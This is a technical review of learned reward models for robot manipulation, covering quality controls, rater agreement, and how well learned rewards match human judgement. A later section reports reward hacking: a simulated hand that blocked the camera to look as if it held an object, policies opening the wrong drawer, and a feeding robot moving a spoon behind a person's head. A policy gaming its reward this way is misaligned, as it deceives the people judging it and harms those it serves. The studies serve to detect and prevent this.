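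Extra rounds of retraining matter more than the number of attempts. In a test of smoothness, Kang and colleagues let the first policy make 1,800 attempts without retraining, and even its smoothest success was jerkier than a typical success in the final round.

The method was also tested on a real arm in two tasks. In the first, the arm picked cans off a conveyor belt. Requesting high speed raised the rate to 13.0 cans a minute, from 8.2 with plain imitation. Keeping only the fastest 20% of successful attempts, without a dial, eventually lowered the rate to 6.3. In the second task, the arm carried wine glasses on a tray. Requesting stability reduced the average tilt from 3.8 degrees to 2.8, and success rose from 31% to 42% over the rounds. Each success rate comes from 150 attempts, so the rise is borderline statistically significant.

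Kang and colleagues compared their dial with two reinforcement learning methods that add a weighted quality reward to the reward for success. For one of them, EXPO, raising the weight on speed from 0 to 16 barely changed the time on the nut task, which stayed between 162 and 164 steps. Raising the weight on smoothness made the motion jerkier. They suggest that these methods are tuned for a success signal and make poor use of a new one, so the result is better evidence about the methods than about merging. It does illustrate Hayes and colleagues' warning that changing a weight may not change the behaviour in proportion.

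The dial can control only what somebody can write as a formula, such as speed, force or path length. Hygiene or the formality of a table setting would still need human labels. A formula can also fail to capture the quality it is meant to measure. Keeping a tray level helps keep glasses upright, for example, but a sudden stop could still topple them.

Separate controls for several qualities can work together, within limits. Kang and colleagues trained policies with six measured qualities at once, and most of the six improved. They chose the six for each task from a list of eight, leaving out qualities that the control didn't affect or that conflicted with the task. When a robot passed an object from one hand to the other, they left out completion time because it conflicted with smoothness. This choice settled the trade-off manually, much as giving completion time a weight of zero in a merged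 score would.

Measured and judged qualities can also be kept separate. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model from Physical Intelligence whose written instructions include a measured speed, along with a quality score from 1 to 5 and a mistake label, both supplied by people. In one example, the instruction is to peel vegetables in about 8,000 time steps, with a quality of 5 and no mistakes. Without these three labels, the model did worse on every task in the comparison, especially in successes per hour. The researchers removed all three at once, so the test shows that the information helps, but not whether it needs to be kept separate.

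### Somebody still has to choose

Keeping the scores separate only postpones the trade-off between them. A policy with five axes needs five targets, and Torne and colleagues list choosing them automatically as an open problem. π0.7 uses a fixed rule that always asks for a quality of 5 and no mistakes, and sets the speed so that only 15% of recorded attempts at the task were faster. Setting that rule still requires a judgement about how much speed to ask for, as choosing a weight for speed would in a merged score.

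Asking for the best of every quality doesn't avoid the trade-off either. If no recorded attempt was both very fast and very careful, a request for both is unlike anything in the training data. The policy may combine the two, as it did on the right-hand peg, or it may sacrifice one without anyone having chosen which. A weighted sum at least states how much of one quality to give up for another, so people can criticise that choice.

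Scores can also be merged without fixing the weights in advance. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, trained a simulated humanoid to walk with five adjustable qualities, including energy use, arm swing and smoothness. They used random weights during training and gave them to the policy as an input, so a user could change them later. They compared adding up the rewards at the start with keeping a separate estimate for each quality until later in the calculation. For each quality, they measured how much its score rose as its weight increased, and how much the other scores changed.

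| Where the qualities merge | Response to own weight | Change in other qualities | Walking task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator, at the reward | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| First simulator, at the advantage | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Second simulator, at the reward | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Second simulator, at the advantage | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.87 |

Keeping the estimates separate for longer reduced the side effects in both simulators. In the first simulator, it also halved the response and made the robot much worse at walking where it should. In the second, it had almost no drawbacks. No method was best on every measure. Some of the change in other qualities is intended, because the five weights add up to 1 and raising one lowers the rest.

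One score may be enough for training when everyone agrees on a rubric. The peeling study had only one expert, so scoring each quality separately would have added labels and targets without settling any disagreement. It also had so few strokes that separate scores would have left very few examples of each combination of qualities.

It still makes sense to record the qualities separately, because a program can merge them at any time but usually can't recover them from a total. The peeling grades are an exception because the six passing grades, from "short, thick" to "long, thin", are the six combinations of three lengths and two thicknesses. Lin and colleagues could therefore split them into separate settings for length and thickness without new labels, and a cook who wanted no skin left behind could ask for long, thick strips.

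## How closely does the learned reward match human judgement?

We can say that a learned reward matches human judgement only if the reward model reproduces the labels of the person who trained it, other people would give similar labels, and people are more satisfied with the robot after finetuning than before. A model could copy one expert's peel grades perfectly even if every other cook would have graded the strips differently. A robot could also earn better grades from that expert without anyone else noticing an improvement.

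### Does the model reproduce its annotator's labels?

Lin and colleagues held back 20% of the strokes and compared the reward model's predictions for them with the expert's labels. The Pearson correlation was 0.88, the Spearman correlation was 0.85, and the model ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly.

These measures respond to different mistakes. Pearson's correlation measures how close the predictions come to a straight-line relationship with the labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relationship. Spearman's does the same after replacing every number with its rank. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the model orders as the labels do, and guessing gives 50%. Suppose three moments have labels of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the model predicts 0.70, 0.75 and 0.20, swapping the order of the best two. Pearson's correlation is still 0.97, because it depends mostly on the large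 gap between the bad moment and the other two. Spearman's falls to 0.5 and pairwise accuracy to 67%.

Lin and colleagues add that the model made most of its mistakes on samples that the expert also found ambiguous. They attribute this to the labels being based on concrete factors such as thickness and length rather than arbitrary taste.

These are good figures, but a model could reach them without learning anything about the overall look of a peel. The combined reward is mostly thickness. If the thickness value and the overall value were independent and varied equally, thickness alone would correlate with the combined reward at

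$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}},$$

which is 0.985 on apple and 0.95 on potato. Under the same assumption, the overall score accounts for only 3% of the variance in the apple reward and 10% in the potato reward. A correlation of 0.88 leaves 23% of the variance unexplained, so the model could have missed the overall score completely and still had room for errors in thickness. In the real data, the overall scores probably vary less than the thickness values, because a skilled operator made every stroke. That would make the overall score matter even less.

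A model might reach a high correlation without distinguishing fine differences in thickness. The reward seems to be zero whenever the knife isn't cutting. Suppose the knife isn't cutting in a fifth of the steps, and rewards during cutting average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A model that detected only whether the knife was cutting, which it could do from the force sensor, would then reach a correlation of about 0.88. These figures are illustrative, but plausible given the reward tables.

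None of this shows that the model failed to learn the overall score. The existing data allow a better test. Among steps of nominal thickness, almost all the variation in reward comes from the overall score, so a correlation there would show that the model had learned something about it.

The test's sample size is also unclear, because the description doesn't specify whether it compares single steps or whole strokes. If an apple stroke lasts about 46 seconds, the 30 held-out apple strokes contain roughly 13,800 steps, but those steps share only about 2,760 thickness labels and 30 overall scores. If the test compared whole apple strokes, a correlation of 0.88 across 30 strokes would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.76 to 0.94.

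The figure of more than 90% of pairs in the right order probably leaves out ties. For normally distributed data, a Pearson correlation of 0.88 would correspond to about 84%. A scale with only a few levels produces many pairs with equal labels, and the pairs that remain after dropping those are easier to order.

The held-out strokes may also be unusually similar to the training strokes. Each potato yielded about six strokes, so with a random split, almost every held-out stroke would come from a potato that also appears in the training set. Holding out whole potatoes would better test how the model scores strokes on a new potato.

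Finally, the expert may have had information that the model lacks. Lin and colleagues illustrate the overall score with photographs taken from the front, and the thickness categories with images from the wrist cameras. The model receives only wrist images, forces, the arm's joint positions and the recorded action. If the expert graded whole peels from the front, some of what determined the grade may have been missing from the model's inputs.

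### Would other people give the same labels?

Disagreement between raters limits how accurately any model can predict their ratings. If one cook gives a strip 7 and another gives it 5, no single prediction can match both. One person labelled all the peels, so nobody has measured rater agreement for them, but several studies from 2026 have measured it for other robot tasks.

In *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), fifteen people rated 105 simulated attempts at tasks such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg. They scored each attempt from 1 (failure) to 5 (perfect) without knowing which of three policies had made it. In *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), ten experts graded real-robot attempts from 1 to 10 without using the policy's identity. *BOT-Scale* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from eight people on 800 simulated attempts.

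The table gives the *reliability* of the ratings, roughly the share of their variation that reflects real differences between attempts and not differences between raters. (The single-rater figure for Xue and colleagues is a correlation, which is close to the same thing.)

| Ratings | One rater | Average of all raters |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 10 experts | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Xue and colleagues, 8 raters | 0.82 | 0.95 |
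| Genua and colleagues, 15 raters, all attempts | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Genua and colleagues, 15 raters, successes only | 0.58 | 0.95 |

If each rating is a shared opinion plus the rater's own error, reliability limits how well a model can correlate with one rater. When the reliability of one rating is $R$, two raters correlate at about $R$, and a model that predicted the shared opinion perfectly would correlate with one rater at $\sqrt{R}$. This ceiling is 0.91 when $R$ is 0.82, and 0.76 when $R$ is 0.58.

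The peeling model's 0.85 and 0.88 aren't directly comparable with these ceilings. The model was trained and tested on one expert's labels, so it could also learn that person's habits, and its ceiling depends on how consistent the expert is. The expert could measure that consistency with little effort by regrading 30 strokes a month later without seeing the old grades. This would also test the claim that the model's errors fall where the expert was unsure.

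In the real-robot data, one expert's grades correlated with the rest of the panel's at 0.91. A learned evaluator's scores correlated with the experts' grades at 0.81, so it matched them well, but clearly less well than another expert did. The experts agreed partly because they shared written criteria and knew whether each attempt had succeeded. A second peeling expert would need the same rubric to agree as closely, and that agreement would still not show that the rubric reflects what other cooks want.

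Comparisons have a ceiling too. In Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboGrade*, two annotators independently compared 200 pairs of robot attempts and agreed on 88%. The researchers' scoring rule, which gives points for completion and progress and takes them away for harm and retries, agreed with the annotators 80% of the time. They describe this as close to human consistency, but the gap is wider than it looks. If each annotator picks the truly better attempt with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

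$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

The annotators' 88% agreement implies a $p$ of about 0.94, so a perfect scorer would agree with each annotator about 94% of the time, 14 points more than the rule did. A perfect scorer's agreement would be lower if both annotators tended to miss the same things.

People agree much less about written text than about robot attempts. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators comparing pieces of text matched the original labels 59% of the time, barely better than guessing. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.25. For quality ratings of robot attempts, it was 0.76 in Genua and colleagues' study and 0.86 in *RoboFAC* (2025). This is probably because whether a robot dropped a cup is less a matter of opinion than how well a paragraph is written.

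When people disagree about a robot, the right response depends on the cause. Navasardyan and colleagues reviewed the cases where their rule and the annotators differed, and found that annotators had sometimes overlooked a brief retry or collision. Labelling each event separately can correct such errors. Annotators also cited speed, which the rule doesn't score directly. More careful viewing wouldn't remove that disagreement, because it comes from different views of what counts as quality.

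A third cause appeared in the preferences from RoboArena, the study in which evaluators compared policies on real robots. Some evaluators counted lifting an object as success even if the robot then dropped it, which an agreed definition of success would have settled. Among pairs of successful attempts that evaluators called equal, the rule scored only 35% as equal, mostly because it deducted points for retries and minor harm that evaluators apparently didn't mind.

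Adding a few annotators would help a lot with error. The reliability of an average of $k$ raters is

$$\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R},$$

so at a single-rater reliability of 0.58, three raters reach 0.81. For the peeling study, two more experts could grade all 350 apple and potato strokes for 700 extra overall scores, a small number next to the thickness labels. Averaging removes careless mistakes but also hides real differences in taste, so it would be worth keeping the individual grades.

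### Agreement among successful attempts

In Genua and colleagues' study, one rater's reliability fell from 0.82 to 0.58 when the researchers excluded failed attempts. Most of the easy agreement was about whether the robot had done the task. Finetuning for quality depends on the harder judgement of how well the robot did it, because the base policy can usually do the task already.

Learned rewards do far worse than people at matching human judgement. The next table gives the correlation between automatic scores and human judgements, with and without failed attempts. Robometer is the general reward model trained on progress and comparisons. The Robo-Dopamine score measures how steadily a learned progress estimate rises.

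| Score | Human judgements from | All attempts | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | Xue and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Robometer | Navasardyan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Robo-Dopamine progress | Xue and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model | Genua and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| BOTScorer | Xue and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| SPECTRA | Genua and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.61 |

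Some drop is unavoidable, since successes differ less from each other and the same amount of noise then hides more of the difference. But the average of fifteen raters still had a reliability of 0.95 among successes, so people do see shared differences there. A correlation of 0.06 means that Robometer's score says almost nothing about them. (The 0.73 and 0.22 in the second row come from one reviewer who ranked 10 to 15 attempts at each of three tasks, so they are rough.)

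The two scores that held up best check for specific faults. BOTScorer, from Xue and colleagues, detects seven kinds of deviation, such as a poor grasp or a collision, and subtracts a fixed penalty for each. SPECTRA, from Genua and colleagues, learns from 30 scripted demonstrations how precisely objects must line up at each stage, and lowers the score when they don't. The comparison with rival models somewhat favours BOTScorer, because its detector was trained on about 1,900 labelled examples of such faults and the rivals had no comparable training. SPECTRA works only with rigid objects, so it can't be used on a strip of peel.

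Even among successful attempts, what people reward depends on the task. Smoother attempts tended to get higher ratings when a robot closed a drawer (correlation 0.54). They tended to get lower ratings when it inserted a peg (−0.55), because raters cared about how precisely the peg met the hole. These correlations are uncertain because they come from 14 drawer attempts and 9 peg attempts, but they're a good reason not to assume that a general measure of smoothness will be adequate for peeling.

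The peeling model was trained on labels for its own task, so it may do much better than a general reward model. But Lin and colleagues report only one set of correlations for all held-out strokes, including any gouges and approaches. Recalculating them for just the strokes with an overall score above 3 would show how well the model separates good peels from acceptable ones.

### Are people more satisfied with the robot?

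Accuracy and agreement do not show whether people like the finetuned robot better. Srivastava, Wang and colleagues asked people directly in *ROSETTA*. Annotators from the freelance marketplace Upwork watched a video of a robot and wrote what they wanted changed in everyday language, such as "Actually red". The language model GPT-4o interpreted the request in context and planned stages to reward, and a second model, o1-mini, wrote the reward as code. Reinforcement learning in simulation then trained new policies on several versions of that code.

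The same annotator watched the results, picked the best video and compared it with the previous one. In a survey, the annotator reported whether the robot had followed the request, whether anything had got worse, whether the robot had made unrequested changes, and whether they were more satisfied than before. The annotator could then make another request. The study covered 116 requests in 35 sequences of two to four.

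Annotators were more satisfied after 86% of the requests. The average success rate was 87%, but success and satisfaction often disagree, because "success" means meeting the condition in the generated code, which may not be what the person asked for. If the code doesn't reflect an unusual request and barely changes the old reward, the robot can succeed nearly every time and still leave the person dissatisfied.

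Annotators sometimes preferred a less successful policy. One asked the robot to push a ball along the table to a place beside a bin. Some policies achieved a high success rate by picking the ball up and putting it there. The annotator preferred a policy that pushed the ball gently but never succeeded, presumably because pushing mattered more than where the ball ended up. Only 66% of the policies that people chose had the highest success rate among the options. Between the first and fourth requests in a sequence, success fell from 95% to 78%. The share of annotators who were more satisfied fell from 90% to 80% at the second and third requests, but returned to about 90% at the fourth.

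Part of this gap may arise because an annotator who watches one video of each policy can judge the style of the movement, but can't tell whether the policy usually succeeds or succeeded once by luck.

The 86% is also easier to reach than it sounds. Annotators read in the survey that the researchers had tried to follow their feedback, which encourages favourable answers. Choosing the best of several videos also raises the figure. If three new videos and the old one differed only by luck, the best of the four would be a new one 75% of the time. The old video was also at a disadvantage because the annotator had just asked for something it didn't show.

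A comparison with two earlier methods, Eureka and Text2Reward, partly deals with these problems, because all three methods' videos went through the same selection. Srivastava and colleagues report 33% better satisfaction with ROSETTA. Its advantage came from requests that changed the task, such as a new stacking order. When people asked the robot to do the same task better, the earlier methods did about as well. Asking for better peeling is a request to do the same task better, so the 33% figure is weak evidence about peeling.

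The satisfaction figures also come from simulation. The researchers also tested a real arm that stacked cubes, using four sequences of two requests each. Its success rate was 72.5% after the first request and 80% after the second, but they report no satisfaction scores for the real robot.

The peeling study graded its test peels with the same rubric that fed into the reward, so higher scores show only that the robot improved by that rubric. The rubric may have left out something that people eating or cooking the apple would care about.

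Other studies report useful gains but measured them by task outcomes and simulator readings. Genua and colleagues trained policies on the 100 real demonstrations that SPECTRA scored highest. These policies succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts on each of two tasks, compared with 5 and 6 for policies trained on random demonstrations. Navasardyan and colleagues selected simulated training data by their quality score. With the smallest training set, the resulting policy had harmful events such as collisions and drops in 32% of attempts, compared with 40% when the data were selected by success alone. None of these studies had outside judges compare a robot before and after preference-based finetuning without knowing which was which.

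For peeling, such a test would only require showing people pairs of photographs, each with one strip cut by the base policy and one cut by the finetuned policy. These people should have had no part in writing the rubric. If they preferred the finetuned strip 75% of the time, about 30 pairs would usually be enough to show a real preference. Each pair should use new strips, because having 30 people judge the same two would measure how much their tastes differ rather than which policy usually peels better.

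## When does the learned reward credit behaviour that people would reject?

A reward model's scores can closely match people's judgements of recorded attempts and still reward the wrong behaviour when a robot trains on them. Training changes what the robot does, so the model may have to score behaviour that was not in its own training data. If it scores some of that behaviour too highly, the robot learns to do more of it. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or reward exploitation.

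Even errors with no upward bias lead a robot to favour overrated behaviour. Suppose a model's score for a peel equals the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a robot makes 10 equally good peels and learns from the one with the highest score, that score is too high by about 1.5 points on average. With 100 peels, it is too high by about 2.5. The harder a robot optimises, the more it selects for overrated behaviour. Errors also tend to be larger for behaviour unlike the labelled examples, which a robot tries as it explores. Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they fitted the reward only to judgements from the start of training, so people had to keep judging new clips as the behaviour changed.

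In a well-known early case, the error came from the human labels rather than the reward model. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint. They rewarded this behaviour. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. Comparing the reward model with held-out labels wouldn't have revealed the failure, because those labels contained the same mistake.

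### Opening the wrong drawer

A robot's exploitation of its reward can also go unnoticed while the robot gets better at its task. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a diffusion policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Some runs used a learned reward model, Robometer or its rival RoboReward, and others used the simulator's own signal for whether the middle drawer had opened. At the start, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%.

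| Reward used in training | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The last figure, +1.6, is within the margin of error. The team also ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for each reward they tested. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the completion signal.

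The cause is the exponential weighting that also appears in the peeling method. Under a KL penalty, the best policy weights each behaviour's original frequency by $e^{\beta r}$, so a behaviour that scores well above the ones it can replace becomes more common, even if it scores below success. Suppose successes score 0.6, wrong-drawer failures 0.5 and all other failures 0.1. With a $\beta$ of 2, successes rise from 17% to 32% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 21%, while the other failures become less common. With a $\beta$ of 20, successes reach 90% and wrong-drawer failures fall to 10%. If the two scored the same, the ratio between them would not change at any $\beta$.

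Robometer barely distinguished successes from wrong-drawer failures. It scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer failure 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Across all failures, the figure was 85%, which hid the problem because most failures were of other kinds that Robometer recognised easily.

A team can check for this before training by scoring the starting policy's attempts, sorting the failures by type and seeing whether any type scores above the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues used this rule on a task where the robot had to stack one of two cubes, to predict which of three arrangements Robometer training would make worse. Stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but didn't rise in the other two. For peeling, the failure types might be gouges, torn strips, short strips and strokes where the blade never cut.

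### How do reward models rate clumsy and unsafe behaviour?

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models for robots need far more recordings of bad behaviour, because most existing datasets contain little except successful demonstrations. They tested three models that score a video against an instruction:

- ReWiND, which learned from expert demonstrations and from altered copies that stand in for failures.
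- GVL, a method that asks a general vision-language model (GPT-5 in this test) to score frames in random order.
- Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model finetuned to estimate progress.

The test covered 723 tasks, each with two to six attempts scored by RoboArena's human evaluators. For every pair of attempts with different human scores, Tian and colleagues checked whether a model's total reward put the two in the same order. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly when the robot picked up and placed objects, but only 52% to 62% when it used a tool, such as a whiteboard eraser. Guessing would give 50%.

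Tian and colleagues conclude that all three models systematically over-reward clumsy, unsafe and shortcut behaviour, but they don't report how often this happens. The accuracy figures don't measure how often either, because a model can also rank a pair wrongly by underrating the better attempt. Their direct evidence of overrating is a few examples. In one, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. In another, ReWiND and GVL kept raising their scores while a robot spilled nuts outside the plate.

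The totals add up the scores for every time step, which favours long recordings and may also explain some of the errors. A failed attempt that hovers at 0.5 for 60 steps gets 30 points, while a success that averages 0.8 over 30 steps gets 24. Unless the recordings were equally long, some pairs could come out in the wrong order even if every score was reasonable.

Tian and colleagues improved GVL's accuracy by adding a few examples of failure to its instructions, without retraining the model. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference, but adding videos of failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding a score for each moment of a failed attempt raised it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. To get those scores, they sampled GVL ten times for a pair of attempts and kept an answer that agreed with the human preference. The failures came from the same tasks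 as the test attempts, so the gain might be smaller on a task for which the model had no examples of failure.

Retraining on failures can also take little compute. Liang and colleagues finetuned Robometer in about eight hours on one graphics card, using a dataset with 9,440 failures and 1,282 successes. Afterwards, its progress estimate fell sharply when the robot dropped or spilled something.

### Manufacturing failures

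Real failures take robot time to collect and can damage equipment, so some teams make them artificially. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successful recordings into failures. They kept a video but changed its instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the robot had finished. AI models wrote the new instructions and checked the scores, which run from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). People then verified the 2,831 examples in the test set.

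RoboReward-8B, the larger of the two resulting models, was off by 0.665 points on average, slightly better than GPT-5 mini at 0.691. The smaller model was off by 0.845 points. When the team trained it without the manufactured failures, its error was 1.450 points, worse than the 1.032 of the general model they had started from. Most of the remaining training videos deserved a 5, so training had probably taught the model to score too high.

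The benefit disappeared on the real policy failures from RoboArena, where the smaller model's error was 0.806 with manufactured failures and 0.797 without them. This makes sense because a relabelled or shortened video still shows skilled movement, so a model can learn from it what an unfinished job looks like, but not a clumsy one. For example, cutting a peeling video in half would produce a convincing example of a strip that is too short, but not of a torn strip.

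Reinforcement learning on a real robot arm with rewards from RoboReward-8B raised success from 5% to 50% on moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer. With rewards from a person, success reached 75% and 90%. Each figure is based on 20 trials. Lee and colleagues also found in simulation that more accurate reward models produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But the wrong-drawer result shows that a rising success rate can hide a failure that is becoming more common. This happened with RoboReward-8B even though its training on changed instructions was meant to make its rewards depend on the task the robot was given.

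Machine-made labels can also contradict each other. In the follow-up *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had an AI model both score and compare attempts from the RoboReward videos. The scores contradicted the comparisons in about 20% of pairs. The researchers then adjusted the scores to fit the comparisons, which agreed better with human experts.

In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) created physical failures in a simulator instead of editing successes. They turned off collision avoidance so the arm hit things, shifted the grasp so the gripper closed on air, and twisted the hand so it dropped the object it was carrying. They also added noise to the joints to make the motion jittery, and included attempts in which the robot recovered from a collision. A rule scored every moment from 0 to 1. In a drop, for example, the score rose until the object fell and then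 declined.

DenseReward's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.230 for RoboReward-8B and 0.131 for a version of DenseReward trained without failures. The comparison with RoboReward favours DenseReward, because RoboReward was trained to score whole attempts, while DenseReward was trained on the same kind of moment-by-moment labels that the test used. On recordings of real robots, DenseReward's error was 0.259, about three times its overall average.

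Adding DenseReward to reinforcement learning on a real robot arm raised success from 60% to 80% on stacking cups and from 40% to 70% on putting a ball in a basket. Each figure comes from only 10 trials, and the gain could be due to chance even when the tasks are pooled (p = 0.19). The scoring rule also sets the penalty for jittery movement, so the model learns the researchers' choice of penalty, which may differ from how much people mind the jitter.

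### When the model learns the wrong cue

More failures don't help if an irrelevant feature also separates them from the successes. *Causal confusion* occurs when a model relies on a feature that is only correlated with the preferred attempts. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) first systematically studied this problem for rewards learned from preferences in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For each of three simulated tasks, they used a known reward to generate more than 52,000 comparisons, fitted a reward model to them, and trained a policy on the learned reward.

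| Task | Test pairs in the right order | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost every recorded attempt approached the mouth from the front. Let $d$ be the signed distance from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward rises as $|d|$ decreases, but a reward that rises as $d$ decreases fits the recordings just as well. The two rewards differ only once the spoon passes the mouth. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The learned reward gave this behaviour 277 points, compared with 124 for a policy that fed the person properly, so the optimisation had worked and the fault lay in the reward.

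Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant inputs, errors in the labels and missing information can all make the problem worse. The peeling study has some of each. Its reward model receives a general description of the scene, learns from one person's labels, and has no front view of the finished strip. Suppose the operator's strokes improved over the course of each potato. Later strokes run beside flesh that earlier ones exposed, so the model could learn to associate visible flesh with good strokes. It would then tend to overrate a gouge, which also exposes flesh.

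Asking people for their reasons can help to rule out such cues. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, represent an attempt as a list of numbers $\phi$, and the task description and the stated reason as lists $\theta$ and $\psi$ of the same length. The reward is the product $\phi^\top\theta$. They split $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder,

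$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel},$$

which splits the reward in the same way. Training then fits the person's choice using only the reason's part of the reward, and pushes the two attempts' remainders to be equal. A further term stops the reason's part from taking over the whole reward.

For example, a person might prefer that a robot pick up a large red cube rather than a small blue one "because the cube is larger". Suppose the preferred attempt leads by 0.4 on the part of the learned reward tied to size and by 1.8 on the remainder, which mostly reflects colour. Ordinary training uses the total lead of 2.2, which already fits the person's choice well, so there is little left to correct. If the colours are later swapped, the lead becomes 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 and the model chooses the wrong cube. The new method leaves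 out the 1.8 when it fits the choice and shrinks it towards zero, so only size can explain the preference.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks where the larger cube always had the same colour during training. The table shows how often each model ordered pairs correctly on the picking task, using camera images:

| Training | Same colours, two tasks | Swapped colours, two tasks | Swapped colours, four tasks |
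|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 87% | 17% | 53% |
| Reasons as an extra training signal | 85% | 29% | 81% |
| Reasons with the split reward | 98% | 71% | 96% |

An accuracy of 17% means the model was mostly following colour. Training on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, helped even without reasons, so more varied data removes some of the confusion. Not every label needs a reason. In a version without images, accuracy with swapped colours was 82% when every comparison had a reason, 78% when only a quarter did, and 54% with ordinary training on that task alone.

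The experiments ran in simulation, where a program supplied both the preferences and the reasons. In the cube tasks, the stated reason was always the true cause of the preference. A person might say "smoother" when they actually preferred the speed, and the method would then tie the reward to the wrong feature. Hwang and colleagues note that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. The peeling grades already include some reasons, since a description like "short, thick" identifies what was wrong with the strip, so trying the method on that task would need few new labels. It wouldn't help with smoothness, which none of the descriptions mentions.

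### How much room does the peeling robot have?

The peeling robot is far less able to exploit its reward than a robot that learns by trial and error. Lin and colleagues only reweight recorded actions and penalise large corrections, so in a familiar scene the policy could learn a trick like hiding the produce behind the knife only if the operator had done something similar.

Training can still amplify overrated moments in the recordings. If 2% of the recorded steps were gouges that wrongly got a reward of 1.0, and all other steps got 0.85, then with $\beta = 5$ the gouges would have about 4% of the total weight. The effect is modest because a skilled operator rarely gouges. In the drawer task, the overrated failure made up 14% of the starting policy's attempts, so there was much more of it to amplify.

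The penalty on corrections applies only to the recorded scenes during training, so it doesn't guarantee that corrections stay small when the robot is working. If a small correction tilts the blade and the next image looks unfamiliar, the network can still produce a large correction. A cap on the size of each correction would be easy to add.

Staying close to recorded behaviour also makes a good result weaker evidence that the reward is right. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that, on many standard datasets, policies trained from fixed recordings performed well and safely even when the reward was zero everywhere or the negative of the true one. Many of these training methods deliberately assign low values to actions missing from the data, so the policy stays near the recorded behaviour, which was mostly good. The choice of reward may matter more for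 peeling, because several alternative rewards left the robot worse than it was before finetuning. Even so, a policy that peels well after training on good strokes might have learned little from the grades.

The same restriction limits how good the robot can get, although the robot can combine the best moments of different strokes into a peel better than any single demonstration. Lin and colleagues say their method assumes the demonstrations contain useful corrections close to what the base policy already does, and they call its reliance on good demonstrations a key limitation.

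Online reinforcement learning would remove the limit and much of the protection, because the reward model would have to score the robot's own mistakes. The team may already have some of the data this would need, because their finetuning comparisons included 48 failed trials on apples alone, counting five trials per policy. If they recorded those trials, labelling them would teach the model what this robot's bad peels look like better than shortened or simulated strokes could.

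### Does a measurement guard against exploitation?

In the drawer experiment, the simulator's completion signal raised success without making wrong-drawer failures clearly more common. When a reward measures the actual goal, behaviour that only looks successful is unlikely to earn it, but the reward doesn't penalise anything it leaves out. The completion signal gave the robot no reason to leave the upper drawer alone. Luo and colleagues counted every attempt that opened the upper drawer, including those that also opened the middle one, and found that the share rose by 5.0 points under the completion signal, compared with 15.7 points under Robometer.

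Instruments on a peeling robot would have the same weakness. A knife could slide flat over the skin at 5 newtons, removing no peel, and stay within both force limits that Tan, Wang and colleagues used. A thickness gauge would detect that failure, but a very short strip of peel could still get a perfect score.

How a designer combines the measurement with the learned score also matters. On the real robot, Fang and colleagues gave each short stretch of action the reward

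$$r_t = -1 + r_t^{\text{model}},$$

and dropped the −1 from the last stretch if the robot completed the task. This encourages the robot to finish quickly, but a false score can cancel the encouragement. If the model wrongly gives 1.0 to a robot that is holding still, waiting costs nothing. A route to completion with five stretches scored 0.5 and a last one scored 1.0 adds up to −1.5, so waiting would pay better. In their simulated experiments, they scaled the learned reward so that its total over an attempt couldn't exceed the reward for completion. Before discounting, a failed attempt can then never earn more than a successful one, however wrong the model is.

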